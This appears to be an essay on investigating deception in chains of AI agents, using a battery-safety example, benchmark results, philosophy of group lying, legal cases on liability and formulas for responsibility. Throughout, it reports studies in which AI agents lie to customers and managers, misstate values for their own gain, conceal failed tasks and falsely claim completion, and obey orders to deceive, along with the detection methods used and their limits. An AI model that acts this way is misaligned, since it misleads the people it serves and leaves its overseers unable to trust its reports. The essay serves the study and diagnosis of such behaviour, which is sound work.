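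*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that tests 18 models as customer service agents. Each model first sees a company policy and a customer's record, and answers a neutral question such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. Its later conversation with the customer counts only if it answers correctly. In that conversation, the model has a private business reason to deny the refund but no instruction to lie. The models lied in about 24 to 25 per cent of these conversations on average. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in more than half of its conversations.

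The preliminary question establishes only that the model knew about the refund. If the model also invents a fee or a deadline, the benchmark can't show that the model knew this was false. An investigator should also ask a separate question about each claim, since B might know that nobody had confirmed the pack's safety but not know how many cells overheated.

The wording of the questions matters too. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) distinguishes a hallucinating model, which is consistently wrong, from a deceptive one, which is right in one context and wrong in another where a wrong answer serves its goal. The researchers ask each question in a direct and a reversed form to allow for models that favour one answer. For example, we could ask whether a test has confirmed that the pack is safe, and then whether confirmation is still missing. If a model answers yes to both, its answers don't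 show what it believes.

Investigators should question a fresh copy of the agent, not the original agent in its original conversation. In the insider-trading experiment, Onyame and colleagues found that nearly every agent that had already lied kept lying when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger in advance. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B reasoned privately that it needed a deceptive answer, then told the manager that the purchase had been well timed because of market trends. So if the investigator asks C why it wrote "tests confirm", C's answer will be weak evidence. A confession would also be weak evidence, because models are easily led into playing the role that a question suggests.

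Even a fresh copy shows only what the model can work out when someone draws its attention to the question. B may have been shortening text without considering whether the pack was safe. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models how likely their answers are to be correct and, separately, how committed they are to defending them. A model that is more committed to an answer than confident in it might be worth a closer look, but the paper cautions that such self-reports don't directly establish what a model believes.

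Another approach is to read a model's internal activity instead of relying on self-reports. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of other agents' work. When set to wrongly flag 2 per cent of innocent turns, the classifier for false claims caught 56.8 per cent of the runs containing them. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. This could help investigators choose which runs to examine, but the activity comes from GLM, not from the agent that wrote the report, so it can't show what that agent believed.

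### Changing what the agent stands to gain

If an agent knew the truth but said something else, we still have to determine why. A stick insect's appearance is highly adapted to cause false beliefs, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that it is not a good example of strategic deception. To call a behaviour strategic, we have to consider what the agent would do in other situations. With a language model, we can often create those situations and observe its behaviour.

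Suppose B dropped the doubt either to stay within a word limit or to win approval for the pack. The table gives illustrative numbers for how often each kind of B might drop it in 100 reruns.

| Change to B's input | B that cuts for length | B that wants approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 95 |
| The manager has already approved the pack | 60 | 15 |
| There is no word limit | 10 | 95 |

This experiment applies the test of intention from the definition of deception. Each kind of B changes its behaviour only when its own reason for dropping the doubt disappears.

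*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a relay experiment in which the middle agent had something to gain from misreporting. In each round, a coordinator chose four squares of a map and sent them to the first of two simulated drones. The first drone knew what every square was worth, from −1 to 2 points, but the second knew only what the first told it. The second drone picked its square first. Both had orders to maximise the team's score and, after that, their own.

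The first drone misstated 72 of the 128 values it passed on (56.25 per cent), with errors in all eight runs. The errors were systematic. In every round of one run reported in full, it described a square worth 1 point as worth 2 and understated the value of the square that was worth 2. The second drone took the overrated square each time, leaving the better one for the first. Swapping squares would not have changed the team's total, so the only effect of the false values was to give the first drone 8 points and the second 4.

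That pattern is good evidence that the misreporting served the first drone's own score. But the goals were the same in all eight runs, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the drone would have told the truth if it had no score of its own. Runs without the second goal would have tested this.

An investigator making such comparisons needs the same kind of placebo as in a replay, a set of reruns with nothing changed. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after an authority gave it an order at the start. When they delayed the order by two turns, the model deceived in only 12 of 23 classifiable runs. This drop does not by itself show that the early order caused the deception, because they had selected these tasks for the model's deception, and some would probably have turned out honest on any rerun. When they scheduled the order for turn 15,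 six runs were still deceptive, and in four of those the agent had finished before the order arrived.

A false message may also come from a mundane goal, such as following a required format. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks called for a fixed form of answer, such as a choice from a list. When they removed this requirement, the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 failed to report a problem fell from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent. A fixed format can leave no obvious place for "I couldn't open the file", just as a word limit can lead an agent to cut "not confirmed". The format was only part of the explanation, since GLM-4.5 still failed to report the problem in over half the runs.

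A message that stays the same whatever C stands to gain is harder to interpret. C might write "tests confirm" every time because training gave it a habit of sounding certain. In that case, C did not intend to mislead by the definition used here, but whoever trained or deployed it still has a problem to fix.

### Reading the private plan

Many agents write out some reasoning before they act. If B's log contains "leave out the failures so that the manager approves", the investigator has a written record of B's aim from before the message was sent.

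In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such plans precede broken promises. Groups of five agents played six economic games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then chose an action. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 acted against its announcement 96.7 per cent of the time in this game, and in over 90 per cent of those cases its private plan had differed from the announcement.

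In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, the same model had planned to break only 4.5 per cent of the announcements it broke. It seems to have decided to break the rest after hearing what the other players said. Not planning to mislead is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

A plan to say one thing and do another is not always selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents mostly announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, and everyone earned about 3 points instead of the 2 they would have earned if all had ordered the expensive meal. An investigator who finds a mismatch between planned words and planned actions should also look in the plan for what the agent wanted the listener to believe and why.

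Shi and colleagues warn that the plans are self-reports and may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Their instructions asked each agent what it planned to do and what it would announce, and the program showed the agent its own plan at later stages. The plan may therefore have helped cause the action as well as record it. If the chain was recorded, we could test this by deleting the plan from B's context and rerunning B. If B then acts differently, the plan is better evidence of B's reasons than an explanation B gives after a complaint.

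### Skipped checks and missing ways to report

If C was told to compare B's line with the test record, the log will show whether C opened the record. If C didn't open it, C breached its duty, but this also suggests that C didn't know what the record contained. A skipped check alone is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness than of deception. If C also wrote that it had checked, it made a false claim about its own actions, which is much harder to explain as trust in B.

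An agent's silence may not be a choice if the agent had no easy way to speak up. In one test from Guo and colleagues' slides, a dedicated failure-reporting tool cut the share of unreported failures from 92.5 to 25.0 per cent when a file wouldn't open. The drop was smaller, from 97.5 to 87.5 per cent, when the agent had no tool for downloading a file.

Clear orders also help to distinguish deception from error. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problems promptly, the share of failures the models concealed fell from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent. If an agent with clear orders and a way to report still said nothing, an oversight is less likely, but the investigator would still need to change the agent's incentives to find out why.

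### Relays that suspect, don't care or follow orders

Some relays are hard to classify as honest or deceptive. Suppose C noticed that B's line gave no source, wondered whether anyone had confirmed the pack's safety, and wrote "tests confirm" without asking. C didn't believe the claim, so whether it deceived depends on why it didn't ask, which may have been because it was in a hurry or because it preferred not to know.

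One way to test whether C skips checks out of carelessness or to get the pack approved is to give C an easy way to check B's report, and vary whether the report favors approval. If C is careless, it should skip the check about as often when B writes "apparently unsafe" as when B writes "apparently safe". If C wants the pack approved, it has a reason to check only when B writes "apparently unsafe". Skipping the check clearly more often after "apparently safe" would therefore suggest that C avoids checks to get the approval.

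An indifferent relay passes on a message without regard to whether it is true. The agent that made up the dose of Xarelto may have been indifferent in this way. Guo and colleagues suggest that such behaviour can arise without an explicit aim to deceive, because training rewards answers that look complete and agents treat error messages as minor glitches. That seems plausible for the dose itself, since the agent would presumably have given the right one just as readily.

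But the answer also implied that the agent had found the dose in its source, and the agent had just learned that it hadn't. If the agent needed the user to believe this in order to pass the task off as complete, it deceived the user about where the dose came from, even if it had no view on whether the dose was correct. Similarly, C may have no opinion about batteries but can know whether it has seen anything that looks like a test result. An investigator should therefore test claims about evidence separately from claims about the world.

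Models lie far more often when ordered to than when unprompted, so obeying an order to mislead reveals less about an agent's own goals than unprompted lying does. In KnownLieBench, the average rate of lying was about 24 to 25 per cent when models had only an incentive, and about 69 per cent when they were instructed to deny the refund and give a false explanation. The instruction may not account for the whole increase, because that prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples. With distrustful customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 9 to 88 per cent, but GPT-5.5's stayed at zero, so obedience isn't inevitable.

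The exact wording of the operator's instruction matters. If B's operator said "never mention test failures", B might leave them out even when the manager has already read the test record, because it is only following a rule about its text. If the operator said "make sure the manager thinks the tests went well", B has to try to influence what the manager believes in order to obey. We can distinguish the two cases by telling B that the manager already knows about the failures. B will write the same message if it is following the rule, but will have to try something else if it is trying to change the manager's belief.

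An order may also account for only part of what an agent did. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for a playlist of all the recommended songs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a notice to leave certain songs out. The agent left them out and told the user that the task was complete. It did not explain the exclusions, and the notice does not account for that omission.

### The tests on the four variants

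The table shows what we would expect the three most useful tests to find in each variant of the battery example.

| Variant and agent | Input | Asked directly and alone | Incentive changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A invented the test | no test record | says it has no record | invents tests more often when this helps it, if A deceived |
| 2: B hid the data | 3 of 60 cells overheated | reports the overheating | reports it once approval is certain |
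| 3: C held a contrary record | the record | says no test confirmed safety | admits this once approval is certain, if C deceived |
| 4: B followed orders | "not confirmed" | says safety is unconfirmed | drops the doubt anyway |
| 4: C followed orders | "safe if cooled" | says tests found it safe | writes the same claim |

In variant 1, A's empty tool log proves that A had no basis for its verdict, but not that A meant to mislead anyone. The tests from variant 4 still apply to B's and C's changes to the message.

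In both variant 2 and variant 4, B leaves out something important that it knows, and admits this when asked alone. Only the change of incentive distinguishes the two cases. A direct question is more useful for C in variant 4, because C's answer shows that it sincerely believed B's line was a test result.

Variant 3 is the hardest to settle from the log. C had the contrary record, but if the record was one page among hundreds, C may have overlooked it. A mention of the record in C's reasoning would rule that out. Without one, the investigator has to rerun the same version of C's model with different incentives. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the fair finding is that C had the truth in its input and misreported it, for reasons nobody can now establish.

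## When one agent knows the truth and another makes the statement

Suppose B has read the test record and knows that some cells overheated. C has seen only B's line, "safe if cooled", and sincerely but falsely tells the manager that tests confirm the pack is safe. B knows better but tells the manager nothing. If we could combine B's knowledge with C's statement, the chain as a whole would appear to have lied.

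In variant 2, B left out the overheating to get the pack approved and used C to mislead the manager, much as a person might have an unsuspecting friend deliver a false message. C made an honest mistake. B meets all the conditions for deception by itself, so we don't need to add anything.

The difficulty arises in variant 4, where B knew that nobody had confirmed A's verdict, another agent made the statement, and neither intended to mislead anyone.

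### Whether a group can lie when no member does

Shortly after the Second World War, the philosopher H. D. Lewis argued that only individuals act and bear responsibility for their actions. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Lewis thought that respect for the individual's dignity required this view, and that talk of a group acting was at most shorthand for what its members did. On this view, B alone deceived in variant 2 and nobody did in variant 4. The argument from dignity doesn't apply to software, but both verdicts still seem right.

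Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* also denies that groups are agents, but explains how someone can speak for one. President Nixon's spokesman once denied that Nixon had been asked to decide a certain matter. If Nixon knew the denial was false, Nixon was the liar, whatever the spokesman believed. A group has no beliefs of its own on Ludwig's account, so its statement is sincere if the members are jointly committed to acting in accordance with it. A, B and C never made any joint commitment, but the company that runs them could make one, for instance by cancelling further tests because it regards the pack as tested.

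Jennifer Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, goes further, arguing that the group itself makes the statement, even on a subject none of its members has heard of. In her example, a tobacco company authorises a spokesperson to speak about the safety of smoking. A journalist asks whether smoking causes disease X, and the spokesperson says no. The company has now denied it, although nobody there knew the disease existed. A spokesperson speaks for the group even when careless, but only within the authorised subject. C had orders to give grounds for its answers, so by this standard "tests confirm" is a careless statement by whoever authorised C.

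A group doesn't necessarily lie when its spokesperson contradicts what one of its members knows. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, quotes Lackey's definition, which requires the group to state the claim, believe that it is false, and intend to be deceptive about it.

B's knowledge probably doesn't satisfy the second condition. In *When Do Groups Know* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Lackey suggests that a group's justified beliefs depend on a significant share of the members with decision-making authority on the subject. B only writes summaries and has no say in what the company sells. Lackey's standard case of a group lie, described in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), is a tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking causes cancer and agree to announce that it doesn't. The battery company would be in the same position if its managers knew about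 the overheating and had C tell customers that the pack was safe.

The third condition, intent to deceive, is harder to apply. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, imagines a drug company whose spokesperson must say on the spot whether a slow-release opioid is safe when crushed. She guesses that the company believes it is and says yes, but almost the whole board knows from confidential tests that it isn't. The company has therefore stated something it doesn't believe. But the board didn't know she would say it, so on many accounts of group intention the company did not intend to deceive and did not lie.

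Hyska then adds an executive who kept the spokesperson ignorant on purpose, so that nobody could say the company meant to deceive. This is a serious problem for chains, because a developer can keep C ignorant by changing a setting that controls which messages it receives. Some philosophers hold that a group can intend something that few of its members know about, so this might count as a group lie. But for Lackey, a state or act belongs to the group over and above its members only if a person can authorise someone else to do it for them. I can authorise you to speak for me but not to intend for me, so Hyska doubts that Lackey can accept this solution.

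An investigator can still blame the executive, who intended the public to believe something the executive didn't believe. Hyska objects that the company itself escapes the charge of lying. That is a problem if nobody can find out which executive made the arrangement, but it isn't a reason to call variant 4 a lie, since nobody made such an arrangement there.

Hormio comes closest to saying that a group can lie whatever its spokesperson believes. In 2019, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis. Hormio argues that the agency lied even if he believed this, because the statement contradicted years of reports by the agency's own scientists and he gave no coherent reason for the change. A group can know something that only a few members know, provided it is their job to know it and the information can reach others through the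 usual channels. For example, a choir of 50 can know its autumn concert dates even if only the three members who book the concerts know them.

By that standard, the test record in B's input looks like something the company knows. But Hormio allows for inept spokespersons and misunderstandings, and distinguishes mistakes from lies partly by how often the group repeats the claim. A single "tests confirm" would then be a mistake. If engineers complained and the company let C keep telling customers the same thing, the claim would become a lie. This distinction seems sensible, because after the complaint somebody with the power to correct C has chosen not to.

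One of Lackey's footnotes raises a further doubt about applying any of this to AI agents. Three committee members each enter information into an automated system, which combines it and publishes a conclusion that none of them has seen. Lackey denies that this is strictly a group assertion, because nobody intends to convey the conclusion. C is less passive than that system because it chooses words to answer a person's question, and by the behavioural test of intention it can intend to convey something. Readers who reject that test should conclude that C asserts nothing and that only the company's decision to give a user access to C is left to judge.

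### Treating the whole chain as responsible

Another position is that responsibility belongs to the system and that we shouldn't reduce it to single agents. The main reason, given in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), is that decisions in such systems can emerge from the agents' collective behaviour rather than from any individual action.

Voting is the clearest example. Suppose three agents decide by majority whether the cells, the cooling and the casing of a battery pack are each safe, and the system approves the pack if all three parts pass. Each agent thinks a different part is unsafe. Every part passes by two votes to one, so the system reports that the pack is safe, though all three agents think it isn't. Ludwig describes a chess club that chooses a meeting place this way. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), philosophers call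 such a case a responsibility gap, because the group is responsible for the outcome but no individual is.

The paper also reports Braham and van Hees's result that, in settings like this vote, a procedure that leaves no gap in responsibility and doesn't fragment it must be a dictatorship, in which one agent determines the decision. The developer of a chain has a similar choice, although a chain isn't a vote. Giving C the full record and the final decision would make it much clearer which agent was at fault, but A's and B's judgements would then be only advice.

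We can test the whole-system view of deception by treating the chain as a single agent and changing what it stands to gain. If approval were already certain, the final message would change in variant 2 but not in variant 4. So the chain as a whole deceives only in variant 2, as we had already concluded by looking at the agents separately. Looking only at the whole chain would also hide that B was responsible.

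The two approaches could reach different conclusions if a developer tried many sets of instructions and kept whichever led managers to approve the most products. Every agent might then follow its instructions innocently, and the chain would send the same message even if approval were certain, yet the developer would have chosen those instructions for their effect on managers. An investigator would have to examine how the developer chose them, because neither the agents' messages nor a replay of the chain would reveal this.

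### Adding one person's knowledge to another's

The English Court of Appeal considered the same problem in *Armstrong and Another v. Strain and Others* (1952). Strain was selling a bungalow through a firm of estate agents. One of the agents, Skinner, told the Armstrongs that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. They bought it for £2,400, and cracks soon appeared. The building had already subsided four times. Strain knew facts that made Skinner's statement false, but he didn't know that Skinner was making it.

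The Armstrongs sued for deceit, arguing that a principal (the person an agent acts for) and the agent are one in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's statement together amounted to fraud. The court disagreed, because combining two innocent states of mind doesn't produce a dishonest one. The trial judge, Devlin, had reservations about Strain but cleared both men of fraud. The appeal judges accepted his findings.

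Years earlier, as a barrister, Devlin had distinguished two kinds of division between the person who knows the truth and the person who makes the statement. The division is fraudulent if the first person withholds the truth hoping that the second will say something false, and innocent if he withholds it inadvertently. Only a fraudulent division makes him liable for deceit. Variant 2 is a fraudulent division and variant 4 an innocent one.

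The judges also discussed a 1936 case that fits variant 2 even better. An employee named Addis supplied wrong information, which an innocent colleague passed on to the other side. The Court of Appeal in *Armstrong* read the 1936 decision as holding the employer liable for fraud by Addis. Like Addis, B in variant 2 supplies a misleading account knowing that somebody else will pass it on.

*Armstrong* is a less exact match for variant 4 because Strain was Skinner's client, whereas B and C work side by side and neither authorised the other to speak. Even so, people sometimes cite it for the case of an innocent speaker with a knowing colleague. Singleton, one of the judges, said that if a company officer makes an untrue statement when many other officers know the facts, a court may well find, depending on the evidence, that he didn't believe it or didn't care whether it was true. That inference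 is reasonable for people who share an office and can overhear each other, but it is much weaker for C, which has only the text in its input.

In his judgment at the *Armstrong v Strain* trial, Devlin drew another distinction that suits language models well. A man may have once heard a fact and "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain", or he may be fully conscious of it. Deceit requires the second kind of knowledge. An overheating report on page 300 of B's input resembles the first kind, while a mention of the overheating in B's reasoning is closer to the second. Asking a copy of B directly would test only for the first kind.

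American courts have sometimes been more willing to combine what a company's employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew part of what the reporting rules required, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because it did not want companies to escape liability by dividing work into small parts.

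Applied to the battery example, this would treat the company as knowing both that 3 of 60 cells overheated, which A knew, and that nobody had confirmed the verdict, which B knew. C's statement to the contrary would also count as the company's. But the bank's offence was failing to report, not lying. Prosecutors also had to prove that the failure was wilful, and the court relied on evidence of the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. Combining facts can show what an organisation was in a position to know, but it doesn't establish that the organisation intended to mislead.

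A different federal appeals court rejected this method in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims against the government. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while working for firms that created conflicts of interest, and the government said it had falsely certified that it had none. The trial court had let the jury combine what different employees knew. The appeals court threw out the verdict on the false claims because scattered pieces of innocent knowledge do not show that a company acted knowingly. But the statute also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company can't protect itself by making sure that none of its employees learns the truth.

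The second American case is the better guide for deception, and it agrees with *Armstrong*. But *Bank of New England* makes more sense for a duty to report danger, because a company that divides safety work among agents should be responsible for combining the results.

### The maker of a statement and those who pass it on

Even if B and C had both known the truth, a court might have to decide whose statement it was. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors complained that prospectuses issued by a group of mutual funds were misleading. They sued the funds' investment adviser, a separate company that had helped write them. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether to communicate it. Under this rule, the maker of a speech is the person who gives it, even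 if a speechwriter drafted it.

B is like the speechwriter. C wrote the final words, but the company sets C's instructions and can block or rewrite its messages, so the company is a better candidate for the statement's maker. The comparison is imperfect because a politician normally reads a speech before giving it, while perhaps nobody at the company saw "tests confirm it is safe" before the manager did. We could still say that the company exercised its authority by letting C send messages without review.

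*Janus* is a poor guide to who deceived. In variant 2, B isn't the maker of the statement, although only B meant to mislead anyone. The decision interpreted one clause of a rule on securities fraud, and eight years later the Supreme Court limited its effect in *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019).

Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors text his boss had supplied, which described a company as having $10 million in confirmed assets. Lorenzo knew the company had recently reported total assets of less than $400,000. He was not the maker of the statement, because his boss had authority over the text. The court still held that someone who knowingly sends out another person's false statement, with intent to defraud, violates other parts of the same rule.

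This removes the excuse that a relay was only forwarding a message. If C held a contrary record, as in variant 3, and passed on B's claim in order to mislead, it would be in Lorenzo's position. The analogy doesn't apply to a C that believed B, as in variant 4, or to an agent programmed to forward everything it receives. Lorenzo could have refused to send the emails, whereas the programmed agent would have sent the message whatever its effect on the reader.

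Defamation law is much harsher on relays. A person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as though they had made it first, and naming the source accurately is usually no defence. Someone who only delivers the text, such as a newsagent, is usually liable only if they knew or had reason to know what it contained. B and C rewrote what they received, so they resemble a person who repeats a statement more than a newsagent.

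The rule covers only statements that damage someone's reputation, so it wouldn't apply to "The pack is safe". It would apply if A had written, say, that a named engineer falsified the tests. The rule makes some sense for such statements, because each repetition spreads the harm. It would be a mistake to use it as a model for deception, because it can hold an honest relay responsible along with the inventor of the story, and it gives the relay little credit for writing "according to A", which is what we want relays to do.

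### Who answers for an agent that nobody can sue

AI agents aren't legal persons, so a court can't order B or C to pay anyone. The obvious comparison is with employers. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitor's clerk tricked a client into signing over her property, and the House of Lords held that a principal is liable for an agent's fraud within the scope of the agent's employment, whether or not the principal benefits. By analogy, a company whose agent B deceived a customer would be liable even if no employee knew.

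But the clerk had committed fraud himself, and the firm was liable for his wrong. If the law doesn't recognise B as capable of fraud, B has, strictly speaking, done no wrong for which the company could be liable. To hold the company liable, a court would have to extend the rule or find fault in the company's own conduct.

Carelessness is usually easier to establish than fraud. The Armstrongs' lawyer wanted to argue negligence as well, but an earlier decision prevented it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords made claims for careless statements possible. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party that induces a contract with a false statement can also be liable for damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Someone in the Armstrongs' position could now have a claim without combining two people's states of mind.

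A simple example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. A page on the airline's website correctly explained that the discount wasn't available after travel. As in the hard case, one part of the site contained the truth while another made a false statement.

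Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member thought this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and rejected the argument, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. It did not need to decide what the chatbot knew or intended. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply equally to three agents.

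In 2024, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service liable after its software, which processed notices from public registers, wrongly reported that a company faced deletion for lack of assets. The service was responsible even though no employee had made the error.

OpenAI, on the other hand, won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because users were warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and because the journalist did not believe the claim. It also found no proof of negligence or damage. A company that presents C's answers as verified safety information would find it harder to rely on such warnings.

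The battery example differs from these cases because C misled the company's own manager. If the company ran the whole chain itself, it is both the deployer and the victim, and outsiders become involved only when it sells the pack. A buyer might then want to show that the company knew about the overheating because B did.

Courts normally treat what an agent learns in the course of its work as known to its principal. *Re Hampshire Land Company*, decided in 1896, recognises an exception where the agent is defrauding the principal. If a court applied these rules to software, B's knowledge would count against the company in variant 4, where B was merely brief. In variant 2, the company could argue that B had deceived it, so B's knowledge should not count. The company might then be better off with a deceitful agent than with a careless one. That is a good reason to base a buyer's claim on how the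 company designed and checked the chain rather than on what B knew.

### Getting a machine to lie without asking it to

A company can also benefit from deception that it never explicitly requested. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues had people report the results of die rolls and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules for what it should report, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

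Most people stayed honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, where cheating meant spelling out the lie. Only 12 to 16 per cent stayed honest when they used the dial. People cheated more when they could get the machine to lie without telling it precisely what to do, whether they had chosen to delegate or the experimenters had made them.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for language models or for human agents. People did not consistently request more cheating from machines than from humans, but the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions on cheating reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested are now old, and some newer ones refuse more often, as GPT-5.5 did when it was told to deny customers' refunds. The finding about the dial concerns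 people, so better models won't necessarily change it.

An instruction such as "help good products get approved quickly" works much like the dial. If B then hides the overheating, its operator can truthfully say that nobody told it to. Whether the operator deceived the manager depends on what the operator expected. If the operator knew about the failed cells and chose a vague goal so that B would conceal them, the operator deceived the manager. If the operator had no idea that there were failures, the operator was at most careless. Investigators should therefore ask for the agent's final instructions, any earlier drafts, and any results the operator saw while testing them.

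### Several companies in one chain

In the cases so far, one company has run every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this from two other arrangements. Several organisations may put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. In both, failures can arise between agents that no single organisation can control.

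Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, considers a chain of three AI agents, each built by a different company. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But it doesn't specify how to divide liability among three companies whose systems interacted.

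Older doctrines don't fit well either. Product liability law has rules for manufacturers of component parts, but Srinivasan points out that these rules depend on somebody having chosen the parts in advance. A coordinating agent may choose B and C during the task, so no person selected that combination. An employer's liability for an employee similarly depends on finding someone who authorised the work, but a company may not know which other agents its agent called. Courts could treat the three companies as jointly responsible, but a claimant would still have to show what each contributed, and Srinivasan notes that most systems don't keep the records this would require.

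In variant 4, every company would have a plausible defence. X could show that A had marked its verdict as unconfirmed, Y could show that B was as brief as its customer wanted, and Z could show that C had seen only B's line. The fault lay in connecting an agent that left out doubts to one that had to give reasons. Whoever connected them was in the best position to notice the problem.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. The log would also have to record what each agent read through its own tools, because the handoffs alone might not show that B had seen the overheating data.

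Srinivasan's third proposal is for legislators to specify how liability is divided when no person authorised the combination of agents. They could make every company liable for the full loss, divide the loss according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption suits variant 4, and it would give that developer a strong reason to demand good records from the other companies. In variant 2, it would initially put the loss on the wrong company, and without a record of what B had read, the coordinating agent's developer could end up paying for B's deception.

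## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Dividing a loss according to fault requires an estimate of how much each agent contributed to it. A causal test determines only whether each agent was a cause, and in a chain several agents often are. Researchers have proposed formulas that turn these results into numbers. The formulas can give different results even for two agents because they measure different things, and none accounts for whether an agent meant to mislead anyone.

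### How close an agent was to being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) starts with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have changed the result alone. No single supporter could have done so in an 11–0 win, so each seems less responsible for the victory.

They define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. In the 6–5 vote nothing else has to change, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote five other supporters would have to switch sides, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

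Two cases from the causal analysis show how this works in a chain:

- In the skipped-check case, B drops the doubt and C skips a required check that would have caught it.
- In the two-summariser case, B and a fourth agent, D, both leave out the doubt, and C writes "tests confirm" if either summary lacks it.

In the skipped-check case, either agent alone could have prevented the false claim, so B and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1. In the two-summariser case, correcting B's summary helps only if D's is corrected too, so *k* is 1 and B and D each have a degree of 1/2.

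These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 2 in the skipped-check case and to 1 in the two-summariser case. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A voter who decides a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both get a degree of 1, although the second could fairly say that 99 other people voted the same way.

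The degree of responsibility also depends on which possibilities the causal model allows. In an earlier variation, C had orders to remove any doubt it received, but B had already removed it. If the model allows C to leave the doubt in, against its orders, nothing else has to change and B's degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss ruling out unrealistic possibilities of this kind. If the model excludes this one, C's orders have to change first, and B's degree falls to 1/2. An investigator who reports a degree should therefore also report which possibilities the model included.

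### Blame depends on what the agent believed

The degree of responsibility is calculated from all the facts, but an agent has to act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. To calculate it, we list the situations the agent thought possible before it acted, work out its degree of responsibility in each, and take the average, weighted by how likely the agent thought each situation was. In the firing squad where only one of ten marksmen has live bullets, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he has a one in ten chance of holding the loaded rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

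Suppose that in the skipped-check case, B thought there was a 0.3 chance that C would not check. If C doesn't check, B's omission is decisive and B's degree of responsibility is 1. If C does check, no false claim results and the degree is 0. B's blame is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, although its degree of responsibility turned out to be 1.

Blame can also be higher than responsibility. Suppose B, in the two-summariser case, thought there was a 0.4 chance that D would drop the doubt too. B's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if D did and 1 if D didn't, so its blame is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. B had good reason to think that the outcome depended on what it did, although it turned out not to, because D also dropped the doubt.

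A problem with using agents' actual beliefs to measure blame is that agents that rely on one another can end up with very little blame between them. Suppose B is 90 per cent sure C will check its line, and C is 90 per cent sure the line is accurate and skips the check. Each has a degree of blame of only 0.1, even though the manager reads a false claim.

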